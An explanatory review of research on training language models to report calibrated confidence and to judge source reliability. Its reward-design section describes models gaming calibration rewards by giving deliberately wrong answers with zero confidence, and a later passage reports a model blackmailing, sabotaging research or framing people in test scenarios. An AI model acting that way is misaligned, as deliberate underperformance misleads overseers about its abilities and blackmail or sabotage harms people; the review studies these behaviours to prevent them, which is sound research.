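Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. These scores and the hallucination rates imply roughly the following results per 100 questions.

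| | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 59 | 54 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 65 | 48 | 14 |

Claude answers more questions correctly, but Gemini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a mark. Gemini is probably the better choice for someone who can't easily check the answers, though someone who can might prefer Claude.

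Models have improved quickly by this measure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The improvement since then is probably larger than the rise in scores, because in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of all the models but isn't among the top three for net score. It may know less than the leaders, or it may be declining questions it could have answered. We can't tell which from the hallucination rate, because it doesn't show how the model would have answered the questions it declined.

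## Can a language model be trained to report its confidence, and does the skill carry over?

Developers can train a language model to state confidence that roughly matches how often it is right, and part of the improvement carries over to new subjects. Training most reliably makes the model less overconfident. Some models also get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on unfamiliar questions, but others barely improve. Developers have to choose the reward carefully, because some rewards can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose.

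### A reward for honest confidence

The usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, gives a model no credit for expressing doubt, so Damani and colleagues added a penalty based on the model's stated confidence. Their model works through a problem, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of how uncertain the answer is, and states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is still 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that 1 or 0 and the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

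Suppose the model has a chance p of being right and reports exactly p. The squared gap averages p(1 − p), so the reward averages

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The model could avoid any penalty for miscalibration by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, but it would earn a reward of 0. Trying to answer correctly earns more reward, because p² is above 0 whenever the model has any chance of being right. The reward also grows with p, so the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. In principle, a model can therefore become calibrated without losing accuracy.

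### Rewards that a model can game

Suppose a developer triples the weight of the confidence term to emphasize calibration. If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected reward for an honest answer is now p − 3p(1 − p), which at p = 0.5 comes to 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still gets 0, which is the higher reward whenever p is below two-thirds. A model that answered all such questions wrong on purpose, with 0% confidence, would look perfectly calibrated on them.

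Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. They set three conditions:

- Higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
- Reporting one's true confidence gives the best average reward.
- That best average rises with the chance of being right.

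A reward that meets the first two conditions also meets the third exactly when a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest possible confidence. The original reward just passes, because both answers earn 0 at zero confidence. The reward fails if the confidence term is given any weight above 1. With a weight of 3, for example, a right answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − 3 = −2, while a wrong one earns 0.

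A proper scoring rule can also fail this test. The logarithmic score is proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. If a developer adds this score to the usual 1 point for a right answer, a model scores higher on average by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit such rewards by training a small model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The model had to answer questions by combining facts from several passages, some of which the researchers had removed. One version of the reward counted the confidence term twice, so giving up was the better choice when the chance of being right was below 50%.

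| Reward | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, confidence counted once | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, confidence counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Confidence only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When confidence counted twice, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if it was giving up on questions it was likely to get wrong. Models that had learned to game a reward sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

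The results varied a lot between question sets. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, the same double weighting left the model with almost no right answers, compared with 39% to 53% under the ordinary reward. On another set it did no harm, even though the model could solve only about a third of the hardest problems and would have earned more reward by giving up on the rest. Tan and colleagues leave open when gaming occurs. The difference may arise because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model happens to try.

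Rewards that pass the test can still train models to err in different directions. Some penalise a model more for overstating its confidence by 20 points than for understating it by 20, and others do the reverse. The trained models mostly leaned towards the error that was penalised less. A developer of a medical chatbot might reasonably prefer a reward that penalises overconfidence more.

### The same test for certainty-based marking

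Certainty-based marking, the scheme that University College London used for medical exams, passes this test too. Choosing a certainty level is equivalent to choosing whether to answer the question in one, two or three separate quizzes. In each quiz, a right answer earns 1 mark and a blank earns nothing, but an error loses 0 marks in the first, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. Students gain marks on average by answering in the first quiz when they are more than 0% sure, in the second when more than 67% sure, and in the third when more than 80% sure.

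| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with no penalty | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Quiz with a penalty of 2 | Blank | Answer | Answer |
| Quiz with a penalty of 4 | Blank | Blank | Answer |
| Total if right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total if wrong | 0 | −2 | −6 |

The totals equal the marks that the London students received. In each quiz, students do best by following their true confidence, and they never lose by improving their chance of being right, so both also hold for the total. Tan and colleagues prove this for smooth mixtures of thresholds, and the same argument works for three steps.

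The reward that Damani and colleagues used is equivalent to a smooth mixture of tiny quizzes, one for every threshold between 0 and 1, with the low thresholds counting most. Certainty-based marking has only three thresholds, so it can't distinguish a student who is 85% sure from one who is 99% sure.

The scheme wrongly attributed to the university took off 1, 2 or 3 marks for an error. This is equivalent to giving students three copies of the same quiz, each with a penalty of 1. They have no reason to answer one copy and leave another blank, so the middle confidence levels are useless.

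### Does the training work in new subjects?

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 20,000 questions of the kind described above, with some of the passages missing. They tested it on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table compares the trained model with the original model and with a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

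| | Before training | Ordinary reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained task: right answers | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Trained task: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained task: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other tasks: right answers | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other tasks: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other tasks: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

A calibration error of 0.03 is excellent, but Ben, who wrote 60% beside every answer, had an error of zero. The Brier score, where lower is better, is a tougher test. A model that got 62% of answers right and always reported 62% confidence would score 0.24. The trained model scored 0.21, so it did slightly better than Ben.

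On the other tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still about 21 points after training, roughly half its original size. Ordinary training widened the gap. Discrimination improved almost as much on these tasks as on the trained one, a better result than most studies of feedback to people have found.

The written analysis of uncertainty explains only a small part of this improvement. When Damani and colleagues had the trained model skip the analysis, its calibration error on the other tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26. When they asked the ordinary model to write one, its error fell only from 0.46 to 0.39.

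Later results for discrimination are weaker. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) applied the same reward to three models, training them on mathematics and testing them on other reasoning and factual questions.

| On new kinds of question | Before training | Ordinary reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B: calibration error | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B: calibration error | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
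| Llama 8B: calibration error | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: AUROC | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B: AUROC | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Llama 8B: AUROC | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Calibration improved in all three models. Discrimination was better than after ordinary training, but only 0.01 to 0.03 better than before any of this training, so the calibration reward mostly prevented damage that ordinary training would have done. These models resemble the people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained in 1980, who seem mainly to have learned to state lower confidence.

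Damani and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics, and its AUROC on other subjects rose from 0.53 to 0.60. The questions with missing passages may be better training for recognizing uncertainty, because the model can often detect that a necessary fact is missing.

The calibration reward also lowered accuracy more than the theory suggests it should. In the subject used for training, the Llama model got 52% right with the calibration reward and 59% with the ordinary one, although the two Qwen models lost at most 2 points. Lee and Lee reduced this loss by also having the model rate its confidence in its reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proposes training reasoning and confidence separately and reports better calibration in several models, with accuracy as good as or close to that of ordinary training.

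### Why stated confidence gets stuck

Before training, models tend to report the same few confidence levels, such as 85%, 90% and 95%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that they still do this after training with calibration rewards, and that they give the same few values to both right and wrong answers.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that this habit limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. If a model never reports 30%, training can't reinforce that report, even when it would have received a higher reward. In the paper, first training the model on examples with more suitable confidence values improved both calibration and discrimination with five different reinforcement learning methods, without reducing accuracy.

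A model can use a wider range of confidence values without reporting its confidence more accurately. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) added small random changes to the confidence values in their training examples. On a set of trivia questions, the model then used 81 different values instead of 12, but overall its calibration and discrimination were no better.

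### From one confidence task to another

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to express confidence in one way can then do so in another. In the rating task, the model answers a question and states its confidence as a number. In the comparison task, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to get right. Someone with a good sense of what they know should be able to do both.

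In one study, researchers trained models on examples instead of using rewards. For each question, they collected several answers from the model and measured what share matched the most common answer. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence.

The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in three subjects that weren't part of the training. Each cell gives the calibration error and then the AUROC, both for the rating task.

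| Subject | Before | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.18 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.63 | 0.13 / 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.18 / 0.75 | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.15 / 0.79 |
| Law | 0.33 / 0.58 | 0.20 / 0.63 | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.15 / 0.66 |

Training on ratings improved discrimination in all three subjects. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on common misconceptions, where the model was already fairly well calibrated. The model may have learned to lower its confidence in general, which would worsen calibration wherever it wasn't very overconfident.

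Training the model on one task, either comparing questions or rating its answers, didn't reliably help it with the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the skill carried over to a new subject but not to a new format. The petroleum engineering students' gain mostly disappeared when the subject changed, even though the format stayed the same.

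Training on both tasks gave the best results in the table, which fits the classroom evidence that varied practice helps. But it wasn't the best approach for every model. Meta's Llama 3.1 also got better at rating when it trained on both tasks, but it was worse at comparing than a version trained only to compare.

### Long answers and tools

A chatbot's reply often contains many claims, and a single confidence score for the whole reply can't show which of them are doubtful. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that attaches a confidence score to each sentence and rewards scores that match whether the sentence is factually correct.

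A model can also be trained to list several possible answers, each with its own confidence. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* by extending the calibration reward to cover lists. Given a patient's symptoms, the model might answer tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. In a test of medical diagnosis, its lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But the list-trained model's first choice was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

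Using tools can make a model's confidence more or less accurate. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that models became overconfident when they used tools that gather evidence, whose results can be unreliable. Aslett and colleagues found a similar problem in people, who were more likely to believe false news after looking it up online. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tools that verify an answer helped keep the model's reasoning grounded because they give definite feedback. The paper also reports that a reward designed for tool use reduced calibration error, and that the gain carried over from a simulated search tool to real ones.

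Agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, need to judge whether they will complete the whole task, which is harder than judging whether one answer is right. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a Qwen agent to report its chance of success after each action as it worked on tasks in a simulated household that it could explore only through text.

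The agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward, but Hathidara points out that much of this came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Before training, it reported 48% confidence on average, although only about 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that reported 5.7% at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054. The trained versions scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so at least one was hardly better than an agent that always gave the same number.

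Discrimination improved somewhat. In the first three steps of a task, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara traced this to the agent recognising sooner which tasks it would fail. When it tried the same task several times, it did not get better at telling which attempts were going wrong. Even so, it got better at recognising hard tasks, which the 1980 trainees did not.

Hathidara repeated the experiment in a second simulated world, where the agent did get better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the early steps. But the agent had trained in that world too, so this isn't evidence that the skill carries over.

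### Do people and models learn from their own results?

People who have just taken a test have some idea how they did, even before it is marked. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can also use the experience of doing a task to judge their performance. In one study, people and chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches were meant to show. They predicted their scores after a short practice round, then estimated them again at the end without having seen the answers.

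| Average out of 20 | Right | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

Gemini got less than one sketch right on average, but its confidence was higher after the task than before. ChatGPT's prediction was more accurate than most people's, but its estimate afterwards was less accurate. People's individual estimates were off by 3.0 sketches before the task and 2.4 after it.

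Cash and colleagues suggest that people judge their confidence partly by feelings that a chatbot doesn't have, such as how easily an answer came to mind. This would fit Janssen and Lazonder's finding that training improves people's judgments of answers they have just given more than their predictions of how they will do.

The human advantage was smaller in two trivia studies. In the first, people became slightly underconfident afterwards and were no more accurate. In the second, their improvement was too small to be statistically significant. Claude Haiku 3.5 improved in both studies, while Claude Sonnet improved in one and got worse in the other. People also weren't better in general at discrimination, which means using confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. In the first study, they did no better than chance, while three of the four chatbots did somewhat better.

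In a different experiment, reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people overestimated their accuracy by 4 points, far less than any model with similar accuracy did. Companies have since replaced all the chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested, so newer ones may judge their own results better.

These experiments measure how well a chatbot learns from its results during a conversation, when its weights don't change and it can use only what is already in the text. Training by reinforcement learning does change the weights. The Qwen agent learned from its failures this way, though it mostly learned which tasks were too hard for it.

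### Do reasons transfer better than examples?

Teachers often assume that students who understand why a rule exists will apply it more widely. The best measurements of this in language models concern ethics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time.

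They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaved well. This reduced misconduct only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, misconduct fell to about 3%.

A different kind of training did just as well with far less text. Its examples showed a user facing an ethical dilemma and the model giving thoughtful advice. They were quite unlike the test, because the model itself had no decision to make. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the model trained this way behaved better across a broader range of situations than models trained on scenarios resembling the test.

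The effect of the reasons is hard to separate from the quality of the writing. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles for it. Without that revision, misconduct was 19%, even though the examples were still advice about dilemmas. So advice alone isn't enough, and better answers may account for part of the apparent effect of the reasons.

Smaller experiments give mixed support. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) taught small models three behaviours, including a rule about putting answers in a box, and found that training on the reason for a behaviour made it carry over better than training on examples alone. But in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), both models tested applied certain principles less well when demonstrations of a model following them were replaced with the same amount of text describing that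 behaviour. Descriptions aren't quite the same as reasons, but the result suggests that examples still matter.

The reasons a model is given may also determine what it learns from examples. In an experiment by Anthropic, two copies of a model learned the same cheese preferences from identical examples. Before this training, one copy had read documents that attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, while the other had read documents that attributed them to support for America. The two copies generalised differently after training.

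None of these experiments involved confidence. The closest test comes from Damani and colleagues, who had a stronger model write analyses of what was uncertain in 500 solutions to mathematics problems. They trained their model on these analyses before using the calibration reward. In other subjects, its calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.25 without this step, and its AUROC was 0.66 rather than 0.60, but its accuracy was 44% rather than 51%. We can't tell whether the analyses themselves helped, because Damani and colleagues didn't also train a model on the same 500 solutions with confidence ratings but no analyses.

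### Where models are unlike students

A model gets much more feedback than a student. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees answered 2,200 questions and received 11 summaries of how they had done. The Qwen model trained on 20,000 questions and received a separate reward for every answer. The household agent made only 2,880 attempts at tasks, though each had many steps, so quantity isn't the only difference. Some of Händel's students also seem to have left their feedback unread, which a model can't do.

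Researchers can also measure a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question ten times and checking how often its answers agree. This wouldn't work with a student, who would remember the earlier answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that training on this agreement was enough to teach discrimination, which means giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. They needed to know which answers were correct only to set the right level of confidence. Without that step, the AUROC, which measures discrimination, was about the same, but the calibration error was much higher, for example 0.31 instead of 0.05 on a set of academic questions.

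*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model's internal activity and concluded that the signal of uncertainty already exists after pre-training, and that calibration training helps the model put it into words. The Qwen agent's stated confidence was also, at first, a worse guide to its success than the probabilities it assigned to its own words. Students may have similar useful signals, but a teacher can't read them.

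Hope for a good grade or fear of failing can also distort a student's confidence ratings, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest average score, as proper scoring rules assume. The theory behind these rules therefore describes models better than students, but mistakes in the reward are more dangerous with models. Hardly any student would fail an exam on purpose to look well calibrated, but the model rewarded only for the accuracy of its confidence ratings ended up with almost no right answers.

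Models are often overconfident without having a grade to hope for, so wishful thinking probably isn't the whole explanation for overconfidence in students either.

Students may become less careful when they no longer lose marks for mistakes, but a model's weights stay the same once training ends, so it keeps what it learned when nobody is scoring its answers. Further training could still change its behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics raised one Qwen model's calibration error on other subjects from 0.34 to 0.48, so a developer who trains a model to be calibrated and later rewards only right answers may undo some of that training.

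## Can a language model be taught to check who is behind a source?

Language models can often tell which of two sources is more reliable, but they make little use of this knowledge when answering questions. Asking them to rate a source before relying on it helps a little. Researchers have also built systems that imitate lateral reading, but the reports these systems produce contain only a small part of what a careful reader would want to know. There is very little evidence so far that training can teach a model to investigate a source it doesn't recognise.

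Language models get information from their training text and, in many chatbots, from web pages that they find while answering and add to the prompt. A model can see where a retrieved page comes from and could look up the publisher. It has much less information about the source when it uses something from its training text, because it may have no record of where that came from.

### What convinces a model?

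For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. Models read one paragraph for each side and answered yes or no. A paragraph counted as convincing if models often sided with it. Adding a sentence saying that the text was about the question made a paragraph considerably more convincing. Adding scientific references made no difference or made it slightly less convincing.

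Wan and colleagues were concerned that models ignored features people care about, such as references. But references can mislead readers, and they misled some of the historians who looked at the American College of Pediatricians' article. The models' reliance on relevance is a bigger problem, because relevance is easy to fake. The models also had little chance to consider who was behind a page, because the researchers didn't show them web addresses or dates.

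Later models do respond to the name of a source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting descriptions of an invented person, building or event, and measured how their answers changed when each description came with a source. The models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

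These sources were invented, so the models must have learned something about kinds of source, not just a list of famous names. But a dishonest publisher can exploit this by choosing an official-sounding name. Neither description was true, so the experiment measured the models' preferences and can't show whether those preferences would help them find the truth.

The preferences were also easy to overturn, since models could switch to the less credible source's version when the prompt repeated it. This is worrying because searches for a false story often turn up copies of it. Schuster and colleagues trained models to resist repetition. The training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences, even for kinds of source that weren't in the training.

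### Knowing better without acting on it

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) checks whether models can ignore a source that nobody should use for facts. In one task, the only document with an answer came from an untrustworthy source, such as a fan fiction website. The instructions told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if it lacked reliable information. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the dubious source's answer nearly every time.

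A second task adds a good source, so always answering "I don't know" no longer works. For example, an encyclopedia gives an institute's budget as $11 billion, a story gives it as $9.5 billion, and the model has to report the encyclopedia's figure. Models did much better on this task, especially those that reason at length before answering. So they could often recognise the better source, but they tended to use a bad one when it was all they had.

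Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested models on pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable website. Models generally did worse on these pairs, possibly because the two articles had similar styles. If so, the models had been relying partly on style, which a skilled propagandist can imitate.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 132 real news outlets in nearly 670,000 trials. A model first answered a question such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then told it that a particular outlet had given some figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and its accuracy did not depend on the outlet's reliability.

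When two outlets made the same claim, the models should have changed their answers more for the more reliable one, but they did so only 51% or 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Making a model more suspicious of all outlets wouldn't improve this result, because a model that gave every outlet equally little weight would also score at chance. An outlet's popularity influenced the models about twice as much as its reliability, although neither had much effect.

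Newer and larger models were better at moving towards the truth, but no better at favouring reliable outlets. They may just have been better at judging which figures were plausible. Judging plausibility is least useful on subjects a model has little information about, where the reliability of the source matters most.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to find out what was going wrong by having the models rate each outlet's reliability before answering again. The table shows how closely the models' ratings, the published ratings and the changes in the models' answers were related.

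| Correlation between | |
|---|---|
| Models' ratings and published ratings | 0.41 |
| Change in answer and published ratings | 0.09 |
| Change in answer and models' own ratings | 0.46 |

Without the instruction to rate the outlet, the second correlation was only about 0.03. The models' ratings were moderately accurate, but they didn't fully act on them. The last figure may also overstate how well the models did, because they could see the outlet's claim when they rated it and could have marked the outlet down if the claim looked wrong.

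However, models don't always ignore the source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' preferences for particular sources sometimes completely outweighed the content, and that simple instructions often failed to override those preferences.

### What if the prompt says how reliable the source is?

Models can't blame missing knowledge if the prompt states how often a source is right. Suppose a question has four options, and a source picks the right one with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. By Bayes' rule, the source's choice should multiply the odds on that option by

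3r / (1 − r).

Suppose a question has four options and a source's wrong answers are spread evenly over the three incorrect ones. If the source is right 90% of the time, the model should multiply the odds of the option the source names by 27. If the source is right 25% of the time, the multiplier is 1, so the model should ignore the source. If the source is never right, the model should rule out the option the source names.

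In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the models Gemma and Qwen moved towards a source's choice even when told that the source was right 25% or 0% of the time. They also moved more when told it was right 1% of the time than when told 5%.

Some models respond more than others to a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models followed a source to a wrong answer. A version of Gemma did so 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when it said 90%. Claude's rates were 2.6% and 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. The paper cautions against ranking the models by these rates, because following a source that is usually right can be reasonable. Such a ranking would favor a model that distrusted every source.

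### Do research agents cite good sources?

Research agents are models that search the web in many steps and write a report with citations. Most tests of these agents check whether the cited page supports the claim, which doesn't show that the page is reliable.

Agents still make many mistakes on the easier of these two checks. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited three AI search engines and found that only 40% to 68% of their citations were accurate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a later test on 100 research tasks, in which the best agent scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but their factual claims were often wrong. Searching more made the models' claims less accurate.

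Agents also seem to be swayed by repetition. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) reports that, in a test called DeepHalluBench, agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that as of August 2026 no benchmark followed the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the passage cited and the reliability of the source. An agent could therefore score highly for quoting a lobbying group accurately, whether or not the group was reliable.

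### A lateral reading contest for machines

The most direct borrowing from the classroom is a contest at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups compare search systems on shared tasks. *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke) describes how systems read 50 news articles and wrote ten questions a reader should ask about each. The organisers' example was an opinion column arguing that mask mandates had failed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Good questions included whether the epidemiologist it relied on was an expert on masks, and what other evidence there was that masks work.

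Human assessors graded each question from −1 (flawed) to 4 (excellent). The overall score gives more weight to questions near the top of the list, and would be 1 if all ten were excellent.

| System | Average grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry, using GPT-4o | 2.80 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4 with the assessors' instructions and ten example questions | 2.13 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4 with the instructions only | 1.88 | 0.528 |

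A grade of 2 meant that the answer would make readers more confident in their judgment, and a grade of 3 meant that it could change their minds. So the best system's questions were mostly useful. Examples seem to have helped GPT-4 a little, as they helped the people who learned statistical rules. But this is only one comparison.

In a second task, systems searched 87 million web pages for documents that answered such questions. The best scored 0.700 out of 1, compared with 0.511 for a basic keyword search. One question was whether a 100-page report from Moab City existed. Keyword searches found almost nothing at first, but found at least six very useful documents after the organisers' system added terms from the news story, such as the name Gabby Petito. One of Wineburg and McGrew's historians had a similar problem with her search terms.

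The organisers also had a small Llama model judge how useful each document was. It agreed with the human assessors only slightly more than expected by chance, and it often judged useless documents to be useful.

### From questions to answers

The contest continued in 2025 as DRAGUN (Detection, Retrieval, and Augmented Generation for Understanding News). Systems also had to write a 250-word report on what readers should know before deciding whether to trust an article. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026) describe the marking in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents). To prepare, assessors used the open web to research 30 articles and listed the most important questions for each, with short answers. For an article in *The Verge* about a lawsuit against Apple, one essential question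 was what *The Verge* is. The answers included its owner and its record with fact-checkers.

On average, the assessors listed about 18 answers per article. The 28 sets of reports fully covered 5.0% of them, partly covered 7.8% and contradicted 0.8%, so a typical report contained about one of the 18 answers in full and part of one or two others.

This is less bad than it sounds, because a 250-word report can't give 18 answers in much detail, and some answers may not have been in the documents that systems could search. Still, the best reports covered much less than all the submissions combined. Systems did better at writing questions. For most articles, the systems' combined questions covered much of what the assessors wanted to know, though no single system produced them all.

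One team gave priority to documents from websites with high trust ratings. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) reports that this raised the average trustworthiness of the websites used, but that the team's questions and reports matched the assessors' lists only moderately well. Consulting ratings is useful, but it only identifies publishers that somebody else has already investigated, so it doesn't help with a website too new to have been rated.

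Neither contest measured discernment. *From Questions to Trust Reports* notes that user studies are still needed to show whether such reports improve readers' judgments. The reports could also make readers more suspicious in general, since a list of things to check may cast doubt on a good article. In 2024, systems had more trouble writing useful questions about some articles from highly credible sources, where there was less to doubt. A fair test would compare how much people believe reliable and unreliable articles with and without the reports.

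### A teacher's prompts

Mike Caulfield teaches people to check claims with a method called SIFT (stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context). He has turned this experience into long prompts that anyone can give to a chatbot. He published the first, for Claude 3.7, in *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released*. In *Deep Background GPT Released*, he then offered a shorter, free version inside ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's o3 model.

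The prompts instruct the model to do what a fact-checker does, but they don't change its weights. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield recalls using a model to check 50 claims from the MAHA ("Make America Healthy Again") report over a long weekend, and says it worked. AACE's *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*, an interview with Caulfield, says that with the prompt, models reach better conclusions, hallucinate less and find opposing views more systematically. That claim is based on his own extensive testing.

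This is a demonstration by an expert who would notice many of the model's mistakes. It doesn't show how well the prompts work for students, or how much better they work than just asking the same model to check a claim. Researchers could fairly easily compare the prompts with that plain request on a mixture of true and false claims.

Caulfield also suggests a much shorter follow-up question. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong*, describes how Google's AI search usually recognised a fake photograph of the wartime pilot Shirley Slade but sometimes took it for real. When Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against the photograph being real, the reply began neutrally and ended by firmly calling it a fake. Players of the debiasing game in Paris learned a similar habit of looking for evidence on the other side. Testing whether the question improves discernment would also require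 trying it on many genuine photographs, since it might make a model doubt those too.

### Training models to use sources

Developers can also train models to consider each document's credibility, an approach that Pan and colleagues called "credibility-aware generation" when they proposed it in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024). *CrEst* (2025) reports that using credibility labels written by people in this way can significantly improve performance, but the model then depends on somebody else to check the sources. *CrEst* instead estimates credibility from how far the documents agree with each other. This works only if the reliable documents tend to agree, and it could go badly wrong when most of the pages a search finds are copies of the same hoax.

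Another approach is to train a model to judge reliability from the text. *TRACE* (2025) did this with articles from many sources and tested the model only on sources that weren't in the training set, so it couldn't do well just by remembering famous domain names. But the model had to judge from the article alone, which fact-checkers avoid doing, and it could easily have given the College's article on bullying a high rating.

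Reinforcement learning could teach a model to investigate, because it can reward the model for what it does during a search as well as for its answer. Recent methods mainly reward careful use of evidence:

- *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards agents for backing up their claims with evidence and connecting the pieces. It argues that rewarding only right answers lets agents get away with shortcuts and invented facts.
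- *STAMP* (2026) gives credit to the step in a search that first turned up the verified evidence.
- *SOAR* (2026) adds a reward when the source that an agent says it used matches the evidence it actually relied on.

These are useful habits, but an agent can have all of them without asking who runs a website. Under *SOAR*'s reward, an agent that gets the right answer from a fan fiction story and cites the story as its source earns no extra reward for looking for a better one.

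DRAGUN's lists of questions and answers might make a better reward, and the organisers suggest using larger collections for training. A model would then earn credit for finding out who publishes an article and what else they have published. But if the articles come mostly from well-known outlets, the model could learn to recite facts about those outlets. Developers could prevent this by inventing publishers, some honest and some not, and putting the evidence about them on other pages of a simulated web. Including honest publishers would stop the model from earning full reward by doubting every publisher.

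### Learning whom to believe during training

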